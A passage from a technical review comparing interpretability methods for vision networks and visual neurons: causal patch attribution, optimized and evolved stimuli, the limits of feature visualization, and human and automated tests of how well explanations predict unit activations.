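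To test the method, they inserted patches of the original image into a blank one, a few at a time, starting with those that CaFE ranked highest. They then repeated this with the patches in order of activation. The CaFE order restored the feature's activation much faster in every layer they tested. It did slightly better even for features that were active in the expected place.

For most features that Han and colleagues inspected, the most active patches matched the patches that caused the activation. They checked the first 100 features in each layer and found that mismatches were scarce before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they affected about 14% of the features. The mismatched features tended to stand for abstract things such as "three" or "knight in armour". The researchers judged the matches by eye, which they admit is subjective. The insertion test also has a weakness, because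 a few patches on a blank background are unlike anything in the network's training data, and a feature may respond to them in unusual ways.

CaFE locates a cause, but a single patch can contain several possible causes. If a feature depends on the patch that shows a bird's tail, it may respond to the tail's colour, its shape or its pattern of bars.

### Changing a feature and rebuilding the image

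Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate such candidates by changing the feature inside the network and looking at the effect on the picture. Their method, RecSAEI, takes a photograph and finds the patches where a feature is most active. It then changes the activations h of each of these patches to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where z is the feature's activation in that patch and w is the direction in the network's activations that the autoencoder has learned for the feature. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate decoder, which has learned to reconstruct images from the network's activations, then turns the result back into a picture.

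In one example, the top images for a feature all showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have represented the colour, the pose of the tail or being in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail turned whiter and its pose stayed the same.

For a larger test, they used features from two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four sets of photographs, two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet. In each of these eight settings they picked 1,000 features and, for each feature, five pairs of photographs that the network represented similarly but that differed strongly in the feature's activation. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra some evidence about the feature and asked it which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all eight settings and for two of them separately. NABirds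 is the larger of the bird datasets, and bottom examples are the photographs that activate the feature least.

| Evidence about the feature | Average | NABirds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of top examples | 63.6 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.8 | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 67.5 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom examples | 71.7 | 73.0 | 76.9 |
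| Top and bottom examples and reconstructions | 72.7 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding the reconstructions to top and bottom examples improved the score in seven of the eight settings, by about one percentage point on average. Adding bottom examples to top examples improved it by five points, so most of the benefit came from ordinary photographs. This makes sense because the top examples contain both A and B, and a photograph that has B but leaves the unit inactive is evidence that B does not cause the response.

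The test is also limited in all five rows because its questions use natural photographs, in which A and B still tend to occur together. A model that treats B as the cause will therefore often give the right answer. The scores measure how well the evidence helps predict activations, and only indirectly whether it identifies the cause.

In a second check, which is closer to a causal test, Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructed pictures back into the network and measured whether the feature had gone up or down as intended. For patch features, it had done so in 64.4% of cases, whereas a random change would be right about half the time. The figure was 87.0% for features that describe the whole image, which they changed indirectly by adjusting many patch features at once. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of current autoencoders and decoders.

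### What the remedies assume

Decorrelation is the easiest remedy because it needs no new stimuli. The researcher must assume that every feature that matters has been listed, that the response is linear or the stimuli follow a bell curve, and that A sometimes occurs without B. The last assumption is the hardest to get around. If A and B always occur together, the data can't separate their effects, and the answer will depend on a cut-off or an assumption that the weights are smooth. With a large collection of photographs, researchers can select scenes in which A and B differ. This might lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5, which would reduce the data needed from 5.3 to 1.3 times the amount required if A and B were uncorrelated.

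Researchers can edit images to create the cases that natural examples lack. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the ideal as altering a single concept in each image, and contrasts this with adversarial examples, which give no information about the concepts a network uses. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), most methods try to keep edits small by penalizing the difference between the original and edited images. But a small edit can still change two features at once, and an editing program trained on photographs may well add the face when asked to add only the eyes.

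Neuroscientists have also begun to use such edits. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) describes an image generator that can remove the faces from a scene while leaving most other objects unchanged. The program in *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) generates images that contain a concept such as a face, and others that lack the face but keep the things that usually accompany it. It then compares the brain responses that a model predicts for the two groups. But if the model learned from photographs in which faces and these other things always appeared together, the original difficulty returns, and the model's predictions for scenes without the face are largely guesswork. Recording responses from real brains would avoid this problem.

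Even a perfect edit can mislead a researcher who changes only one thing at a time. The "despair" feature responds only when the pills and the frown are both present, so removing either one stops the response and makes that one look like the whole cause. A unit that responds to either a dog's eyes or its snout would stay active when one of them is removed, so neither would seem to matter. Showing all four combinations (both features, each one alone, and neither) distinguishes these cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional feature.

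Synthesis lets the experimenter easily show every combination of A and B, because each can be set independently and their correlation brought to zero. This is much of why Rust and Movshon prefer artificial stimuli. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes a drawback of this approach, which is that the experimenter must first guess which feature the neuron encodes. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) combines guessing with synthesis for neurons in macaque V1 and V4. It generates new images from a written guess about what a neuron prefers, and compares their effect with that of randomly chosen photographs given the same rotations and other adjustments.

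Synthesis also relies on a neuron or unit responding to A in an artificial image as it does in a natural one. Felsen and colleagues found that complex cells were more sensitive to their preferred pattern when it was part of a natural image. An edited photograph keeps most of the natural context, so it is better when that context may change the response. A synthetic image is better when no available program can change A in a photograph without also changing B.

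## Whether natural samples cover a unit's response range and optimized ones stay relevant

Photographs can show what a neuron prefers only if at least one contains something close to the preferred pattern. A set of photographs may lack that pattern, and random noise almost never contains it for neurons deep in the visual system. Researchers can instead compute images that drive the neuron strongly, but they then risk studying responses that never occur outside the laboratory.

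### What a set of photographs can miss

Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 contains the combination of shape, colour and texture that makes a neuron fire at its highest rate. The chance that a random set of N photographs includes at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

This probability is 6% for 640 photographs, 23% for 2,550 and 39% for 5,000, the set sizes in the three experiments below. A researcher whose set missed the pattern would record only weak and moderate responses, and could not tell from them that the neuron can fire faster.

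Adding photographs raises the highest response only slowly. If a unit's activations across photographs followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves that produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average. The activations of those units don't follow a bell curve, however, so photographs may come closer to 24 than the calculation suggests.

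### Images evolved from a neuron's own responses

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for better stimuli while recording from neurons. Their image generator, a network trained on more than a million photographs, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures, and for up to three hours a program favoured the lists whose pictures produced the most spikes. The team also showed photographs and simple line drawings among the synthetic images for comparison.

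The researchers ran 46 of these experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. In almost all the experiments, responses to the synthetic images rose, while responses to the comparison images stayed level or fell slightly. Responses to the best synthetic image and the best comparison image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of these. The difference was not significant in the other 21, so photographs sometimes did about as well.

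One recording site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown than to any synthetic image. The set of photographs happened to include this sight, which the monkey saw every day.

For another neuron, the synthetic images showed a brown object topped by a rounder pink or brown region with small dark spots. Two days later, the neuron responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys among 2,550 natural images. The synthetic images had the spots and the rounded shape but no recognizable monkey, which helped narrow down the features that drove the neuron.

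Ponce and colleagues also tested the method at four sites in V1, where they knew what to expect. They measured the preferred orientation with gratings and compared it with the orientations in the synthetic images. The two agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. In an artificial network, most of the synthetic images activated their target units more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. The synthetic image for a unit that detects honeycombs activated it about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph.

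### Images computed from a model of the neuron

Two other groups trained a model to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to compute an image. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this in 2019 for V4. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes the data, which came from three macaques. The natural-looking images were 640 grey pictures of computer-rendered objects, such as chairs and faces, on random photographic backgrounds. The researchers modeled each recording site using the activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then computed images to drive one site as strongly as possible, or to drive one site while keeping others quiet.

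Both kinds of synthetic image produced the intended neural responses more effectively than the hundreds of natural-looking images did. However, the natural-looking images came from only 64 object models in eight categories. The experiment therefore shows that this set did not reach the top of the neurons' range, but it does not show that no photograph could.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed mice about 5,000 natural images while recording from thousands of neurons in V1. They then trained a network with three shared layers to predict the responses. An earlier version of the study, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that images computed from this model, when shown to the mice, drove their target cells significantly better than the comparison stimuli did.

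The textbook stimulus for a V1 neuron is an edge or a Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades out at its borders. Some of the mouse neurons responded best to a checkerboard or a sharp corner instead, according to Medical Xpress (2019). An experimenter who tested only gratings could easily have mistaken each neuron's best grating for the neuron's preferred pattern.

A model may be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on, so researchers have to show the computed images to the animal. Victor considers such images a demanding test of V4 models. The models sometimes correctly predicted activity beyond the range that natural images produce, but sometimes the neurons' responses differed substantially from the predictions. Ponce and colleagues avoid the problem by using the neuron's own responses to guide the search, and they report that their images could evoke stronger responses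 than ones computed from network models. Their method takes up recording time, whereas researchers can use a model to search for any number of images after the recording has ended.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) later tested whether images close to a neuron's best image would also drive the neuron. The researchers computed a set of varied images predicted to drive each neuron strongly. They also made two sets of control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. One set was random distortions of the best image, and the other was patches from photographs. The distortions produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and the photographic patches also produced a much weaker response. Choosing the photographs closest to a computed image in pixel values is therefore a poor way to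 replace it.

### How the range affects the conclusions

At the 2025 Vision Sciences Society symposium, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce reported that randomly chosen natural images often don't cover a neuron's full response range, particularly in higher visual areas. Models fitted to the images produced during a search for the neuron's best stimulus could predict graded responses to new synthetic images, while models fitted to random natural images often had a lower R².

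Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because the same error gives a higher R² when the responses vary more. A model with a mean squared error of 4 has an R² of 0.2 on photographs that produce a response variance of 5, and 0.8 on synthetic images that produce a variance of 20. The wider range still helps with fitting, because it makes a feature's effect easier to measure. If the feature varies twice as widely and the noise stays the same, a linear model needs only a quarter as many images to estimate the effect with the same precision.

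The range also affects the apparent shape of a neuron's tuning. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, changed the final image of a search step by step in up to 20 ways and recorded the response at each step. After successful searches, 52% of the significant tuning curves were bell-shaped, with a peak inside the tested range, and 12% rose or fell steadily. After unsuccessful searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily. A researcher whose photographs all lie on one side of a neuron's peak may conclude that the neuron keeps firing more as a feature increases.

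A neuron's firing can also fall below its resting rate, and a search for the strongest response misses this part of the range. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Nikos Karantzas, Katrin Franke and colleagues studied both ends of the range in macaque V1 and V4. An animal sees only 7,500 to 15,000 different images in one of their recording sessions, so they fitted models called digital twins to the recordings and used them to rank 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. They also used the models to compute the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

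The photographs that excited a neuron most had similar content to the images computed to excite it. Both showed oriented edges and stripes for V1 neurons, and curves, textures and combinations of colours for V4 neurons. This suggests photographs can reveal a neuron's preferences if the collection is large enough. The images that suppressed a neuron also had features in common. In V1 they often differed from the preferred images in several ways at once, such as orientation, spacing and texture, whereas the textbook account emphasizes stripes at right angles to the preferred ones.

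These results depend mainly on the models, and the researchers list this reliance as their first limitation. They checked the models against recorded responses to 75 test photographs. In neurons that responded to many images, the photograph with the lowest predicted response usually reduced firing below the resting rate. In neurons that responded to only a few images, the models could not identify the least effective photograph, because these neurons have little room to fire less. The researchers also confirmed the best and worst images with a second set of models, but these were trained on the same recordings and may share some errors.

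### Whether a network processes feature visualizations as it does photographs

A strong response is less useful if it arises in a way that has little to do with normal vision. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens with feature visualizations in InceptionV1. They chose units in the last layer because each represents one category, so they knew what the visualization should show. They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

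For each layer, they measured how similarly two images ranked the layer's units by activation. They then put the result on a scale:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

s_vis is the similarity between a visualization and photographs of the same category, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and s_diff is that between photographs of different categories. If the category is cats, a score of 1 means the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza would.

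The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. They rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations there could still arise by different routes. They accept that a visualization may have different edges and colours from a photograph, but the mismatch continued into layers thought to respond to object parts, where a cat visualization should look like a cat. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

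That conclusion is slightly stronger than this test supports. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because many contain sky, and every unit that responds to sky adds to s_same. Olah and colleagues wanted feature visualizations to leave out things that merely accompany the object, such as sky, but a visualization that did so would score lower. The test also covers only one network, one visualization method and the final layer's units. Still, missing sky seems unlikely to explain scores near 0 across most of the network.

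Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can alter a network so that its feature visualizations show almost anything while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

### What the best image can't guarantee

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues asked what a researcher could learn from a perfect feature visualization, meaning the exact images that activate a unit most and least, along with the strength of both activations. They proved that for most kinds of function, including neural networks, this information does not guarantee a useful prediction of the unit's activation for any other image. It does not even guarantee a correct prediction of whether that activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

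A unit with two pixels as input shows why. Let each pixel range from 0 to 1, and compare

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both units are most active for the image (1, 1), with an activation of 1, and least active for (0, 0), with an activation of 0, so their feature visualizations are identical. But the image (1, 0) produces an activation of 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second. A prediction based only on the visualizations would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by at least 0.4 for at least one of them.

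A penalty on large pixel values would distinguish these two units, because each unit's best image would then match its weights, as in the earlier three-pixel example. But the researcher can infer the weights from the images only if they know that the units are linear. This fits the paper's broader conclusion that reliable visualizations require substantial knowledge of the function.

The proof concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show how informative the best image usually is. Ponce and colleagues tested this with neurons in three monkeys. They took the synthetic image from the end of a search and used a recognition network's features to find natural images that were close to it, moderately far away or very far away. The neurons responded most to the synthetic image, then to the closest natural images, and least to the other two groups. The best image therefore carried some information about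 responses to natural images.

Neurons in inferotemporal cortex tend to keep their order of preference among images when the images move, rotate or change size. But Ponce and colleagues found that the neurons kept this order less well for synthetic images than for natural ones. How tolerant a neuron seems to such changes may therefore depend on how strongly the test images drive it.

Ponce and colleagues suggest that their images may be unlike anything an animal normally sees. Victor is less troubled by this, because visual systems also have to respond usefully to things they have never encountered. But he raises the possibility that unnatural images produce patterns of activity across many neurons that natural images never do. Recording from one neuron at a time could not detect such patterns.

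Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also recommend always combining the visualizations with other methods, such as dataset examples, but add that someone can manipulate a network's dataset examples too.

### Keeping optimized images closer to natural ones

Fixing some of an optimized image's statistics at natural values can make it more relevant. In 2023 Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a method that treats an image as a sum of gratings, sets the strength of each grating to its average in natural photographs, and changes only how the gratings line up.

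Take three gratings with 1, 3 and 5 stripes in a given distance and strengths of 1, 1/3 and 1/5, which gives the 1/f² power spectrum of natural images. Lined up in one way, they add up to an approximate edge:

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x

Replacing every sine with a cosine keeps the strengths the same but produces a narrow bright line instead of an edge. The search can therefore produce either an edge or a line, but it can't fill the image with strong, fine-grained noise, because the fine gratings have to stay weak. The method doesn't need a second network to supply realistic pictures, but it doesn't constrain how the gratings line up, so the image may still look unnatural.

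Image generators constrain the search more tightly. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) describes how neuroscientists moved from optimizing pixels directly to searching among the images a generator can make. Its method computes images for regions of the human brain. For most people and regions, a separate model not used in the search predicted stronger responses to these images than to the best natural ones.

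Chen and colleagues also used a brain scanner to test new participants' responses to some of their images designed to affect the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is not mainly sensory. The measured responses were consistent with the predictions. These measurements are better evidence than the predictions for the visual regions, but a scanner averages over many neurons and can't show what any one of them responds to most.

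### What the image generator adds

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce tested how much the choice of generator shapes the optimized image. They ran two searches at once for the same recording site in macaque visual cortex. One used the generator from Ponce's earlier work, which makes texture-like images and, as *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* notes, can produce images that do not resemble any particular object. The other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. When Wang and Ponce used BigGAN to reproduce random photographs, the results tended to look like objects whatever the photographs showed.

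For one site in the posterior part of inferotemporal cortex, the texture generator ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird-like creature on grass. The two images produced about the same firing rate and shared a curved edge, which formed the creature's neck in BigGAN's image. Someone who had used only BigGAN might have concluded that the site responds to birds.

The two generators also differed in how often a search managed to raise the firing rate significantly:

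| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A study of V1 that used only the object generator would have suggested that V1 neurons can't respond any more strongly. In V4, even when both searches succeeded, the texture images produced higher final responses than the object images, at 0.90 of each session's maximum compared with 0.78. In inferotemporal cortex, the two were equal at 0.82. Units in artificial networks, by contrast, responded more strongly to the texture images in every layer, including the last, which classifies objects.

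Wang and Ponce take the shared local features as a sign that inferotemporal neurons respond to parts that recur in many objects. The evidence for this is statistically clear but modest. Two images evolved for the same site scored 0.414 on a similarity measure based on a recognition network, while two from different sites scored 0.397. The generators differ in design and training as well as in how realistic their images are, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference matters.

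At the 2025 symposium, Wang and Ponce weighed this bias against an advantage of advanced generators. These generators produce images with statistics closer to those of photographs, which helps a model fitted to the images predict responses to new natural images. Simpler generators led to simpler descriptions of what a neuron prefers.

Chen and colleagues' images for human V1 may show the same bias towards complex features. The images for one participant contained crowds of people. V1 responds mainly to local edges and fine detail, and crowds contain both, so the people themselves were probably incidental.

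Using two generators, as Wang and Ponce advise, can help show what a generator has added, and so can using one generator for two targets. Tang and colleagues started their video generator from a picture of two stacked plasticine discs and optimized the motion for two regions of the human brain. For a region linked to social perception, the discs acquired face-like features and began to interact. For a region that responds to motion, the videos contained plenty of movement but less social content. The generator can't explain this difference because it was the same for both regions, but the model of the brain that guided the search still could.

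### What a unit can do and what it usually does

Much of the disagreement about optimized images comes from mixing two goals, which are to find out what a unit can respond to and to find out what it responds to in ordinary use. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for a pattern that occurs in one photograph in 100,000, and an activation of 1 for a pattern that occurs in one photograph in ten. Over 100,000 photographs, the rare pattern contributes a total activation of 10 and the common one contributes 10,000.

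An optimized image for this unit shows the rare pattern. A random sample of 1,000 photographs contains about 100 examples of the common pattern and almost certainly none of the rare one. Both results are correct, but optimization shows what activates the unit most strongly, while sampling shows what usually activates it.

Optimized images are better for the first goal because they can reach parts of the response range that a sample of natural images misses. They can also reveal a preference that nobody thought to test, such as the one for corners and checkerboards in mouse V1. Researchers still have to record a living neuron's response to these images, because a model's predictions are least certain at the extremes.

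The second goal calls for a random sample of the inputs the system normally receives, including those that produce weak responses. Cammarata and colleagues came close to this in their study of a curve detector. The usual dataset examples, though natural, are less suitable. In the example above, the top photographs in a large dataset would all show the rare pattern, just as the optimized image does.

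For animals, viewing photographs in an experiment also differs from ordinary vision. Ponce and colleagues showed each image for a tenth of a second while the monkey held its gaze still, whereas an animal looking around sees a continuous, changing scene.

A pattern's share of the total activation is also only one measure of its importance. If the rest of the network reacts only to activations above 5, only the rare pattern in the example has any effect. Researchers can check this in a network by changing the unit's activation and observing the output. In a brain, it is much harder to find out which of a neuron's responses affect the cells that receive its signals.

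## Which examples help people and automated methods predict a unit's responses

Researchers can test an explanation of what a unit usually does by measuring whether it helps people predict the unit's activation for new images. Borowski and colleagues used this test to compare dataset examples with feature visualizations. Others have since applied it to newer networks, replaced the human participants with programs, and adapted it to language models.

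### Photographs against feature visualizations

Each question concerned one channel of InceptionV1. The participant had to pick which of two photographs activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation ranking and the other from the bottom. To help them choose, participants saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. The references were either photographs or feature visualizations made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

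In the first experiment, ten people familiar with this type of network answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with feature visualizations. Without references, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for feature visualizations. With all 18 references, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for feature visualizations. The advantage of photographs therefore ranged from 8 to 19 percentage points, and its direction is better established than its size. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly, although a modest difference could go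 undetected in groups this small.

Researchers tend to publish feature visualizations that look clear, so the first experiment included nine channels picked because they were easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was significant only when both kinds of reference were pooled (p = 0.035). Photographs helped more than feature visualizations on the hand-picked channels too.

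The feature visualizations activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization early, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features, so matching the activations would probably not have made the feature visualizations more helpful.

### Do natural questions favour natural references?

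Every question used photographs that produced extreme activations. The strongly activating photographs, used as references or in the questions, all came from the top 110 of 50,000. Participants could often match them by general appearance without knowing what drove the channel.

Suppose a channel responds to curves, and clocks appear in 90% of its top photographs and 5% of its bottom ones. A participant who wrongly decides that it detects clocks will choose the photograph with a clock, and guess if both or neither has one. The expected score is

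0.9 × 0.95 + ½ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.925

This participant would do as well as the real participants did with photographs. A feature visualization that showed only the curve would more accurately show what the unit responds to, but it would help less if the participant didn't notice the curve in the clock's outline.

Borowski and colleagues expected the objection that testing people on photographs gives photographs an unfair advantage as reference images. They reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs, so the test should use natural inputs. They chose photographs that produce extreme responses to make the task as easy as possible and so find an upper limit on how much the references can help. They add that the precision supporters claim for feature visualization did not help people predict responses to photographs.

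This is a good reason to prefer dataset examples for predicting responses to photographs, but it doesn't settle which kind of reference better identifies the cause of a response. In the 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs, where both options were copies of the same picture, dataset examples and feature visualizations helped about equally. Dataset examples may have lost their advantage because general appearance was much less useful there, but the task was also harder and left less room for a difference.

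Neuroscientists must also choose which stimuli to test on. David, Vinje and Gallant tested models fitted to film and to gratings only on new film, whereas Vystrčilová and colleagues used each type of stimulus to test models fitted to the other. A similar test of network units would add questions about drawings or optimized images. If feature visualizations did better on those questions, part of the gap between 92% and 82% would come from the reference images matching the kind of image in the questions.

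### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the same task to more than 1,900 online workers. They tested 767 units from nine networks with between 6.8 million (InceptionV1) and 89 million parameters. Some of the networks were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

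With dataset examples as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Dataset examples also helped more than feature visualizations in every network where the researchers compared the two. One network had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which should produce cleaner feature visualizations. Its visualizations helped more than those of the ordinary version, but still much less than dataset examples.

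The researchers then made the questions about two of the networks harder. They kept the same extreme references but took the photographs in the questions from less extreme positions in the ranking, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with feature visualizations.

A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so people seem to have learned from the references only what the very top of the ranking looks like. The activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate group at the top, so the researchers saw no sign that units respond to one thing at the top and another lower down, which would have made the harder questions unfair. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably the easy ones in the harder test.

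### Doing well without understanding the unit

A program can do this task by comparing images, as Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) showed in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It uses an existing measure of how similar two images look to people. For each photograph q in a question, it calculates

d(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating references) − (average similarity to the weakly activating references)

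The program chooses the photograph with the larger d, and the size of the difference determines the program's confidence. The unit's score is the average confidence in the right answer.

These scores had a correlation with the human ones of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human data limits it to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

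The program doesn't identify what causes a unit to activate, so its success shows that a high score on this task is possible without finding the cause. It doesn't prove that people also rely on general similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that networks that classify images more accurately tend to score lower. They warn that optimizing networks for this score may produce ones that score well but are still hard to understand.

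People can also find the right answer by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the two photographs, the other must be correct. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Chance was 50%, but people scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 experiment, people had scored higher for ResNet-50 (83%) than for ViT-B/32 (80%), but the gain over these new baselines is larger for ViT-B/32.

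### Sparse autoencoder features in vision models

Colin and colleagues designed two new tests. In one, participants click on the part of a new image where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence. Neither test includes a second photograph that participants could rule out. The researchers applied the tests to sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

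In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, and confidence runs from 1 to 5. The supervised networks learned from labelled photographs, the DINO networks from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

| Network | Location score | Confidence in description |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 3.43 |
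| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating them and agreed least when describing them. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood a feature.

Features that were active in a small part of the image were easier to locate and describe, but this pattern comes from only six networks. A correct click also doesn't show which property of that spot matters. The experiment can't show which references work best, because participants saw a feature visualization, nine dataset examples and maps of the active areas together.

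Sparse autoencoders don't always make units easier to predict. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their program to one layer of InceptionV1, the autoencoder features scored about 0.91, the same as the layer's original units. But in a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.85, the features scored 0.92.

### Explanations written by language models

For language models, researchers usually want an explanation in words, and they have too many units to write them all by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work:

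1. A language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a unit, with the activation of each token written beside it, and suggests what the unit responds to.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads only this explanation and some other texts, and predicts the activation of each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With GPT-4 as the explainer, OpenAI produced explanations for all 307,200 artificial neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model.

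In 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted this method to vision in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid of patches and had a captioning model describe each patch. The explainer received the captions and activations for five of the images that most activated a feature. The simulator then predicted the activations for five more of these images and five random ones.

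The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, the vision model and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one of these set-ups, the score fell to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. They also lose some, so a low score may reflect a vague caption instead of an obscure feature. People also did the task, and their scores correlated with the program's at 0.62. But this comparison covered only two features and 14 images, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

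An explanation can easily get a high correlation when it is tested on a mixture of top and random examples. Suppose a unit's activations are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for five top texts and 0 for each of five random texts. An explanation that predicts 10 for every top text and 0 for every random text has a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations, even though it doesn't distinguish among the top texts. The test also includes no texts that activate the unit weakly.

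### Cheaper scores and rare units

Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. In detection scoring, a model instead reads the explanation and a set of texts, and judges only which texts fit the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that used this method and freely available models to cut the cost about 150-fold.

The choice of texts again affects what the score means. The tests in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) sample activating texts evenly from ten activation levels, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. Fuzzing, a stricter version, highlights some tokens in each text and tests whether the explanation fits them. An explanation that gets the topic right but the words wrong can fail fuzzing even if it passes the less strict test.

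A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts can still give a misleading picture of a unit that is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active in 1% of ordinary texts. The judge, using the explanation, accepts 90% of the activating texts and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. On a balanced test the accuracy is 90%. In ordinary text, the share of accepted texts that really activate the unit is

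(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

More than nine out of ten predicted activations would be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an early audit of GPT-4's explanations, found a similar gap. Even the 0.6% of explanations that GPT-4 itself scored highest were poor predictors of when the unit is active.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

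P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Subtracting the second term removes what people can guess anyway, but the result still depends on which questions they are asked. Feature visualizations added roughly 30 points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment and 7 points in the experiment with covered photographs, although both used the same network and the same method of making the images. Each score measures how much an explanation helps someone predict activations for one chosen set of inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that an explanation that does well on one collection of texts may fail on another.

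### Top examples, other examples and generated tests

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that explanations of features in a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 scored better when the explainer was given examples from across the whole range of activations than when it was given only the top examples. This agrees with the result for photographs, where extreme references failed on the harder questions.

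Examples that leave a unit inactive also help. Gu and colleagues (2026) found that, for vision features, such examples improved predictions more than generated images did. The comparison may understate the value of generated images, because its questions were about natural photographs.

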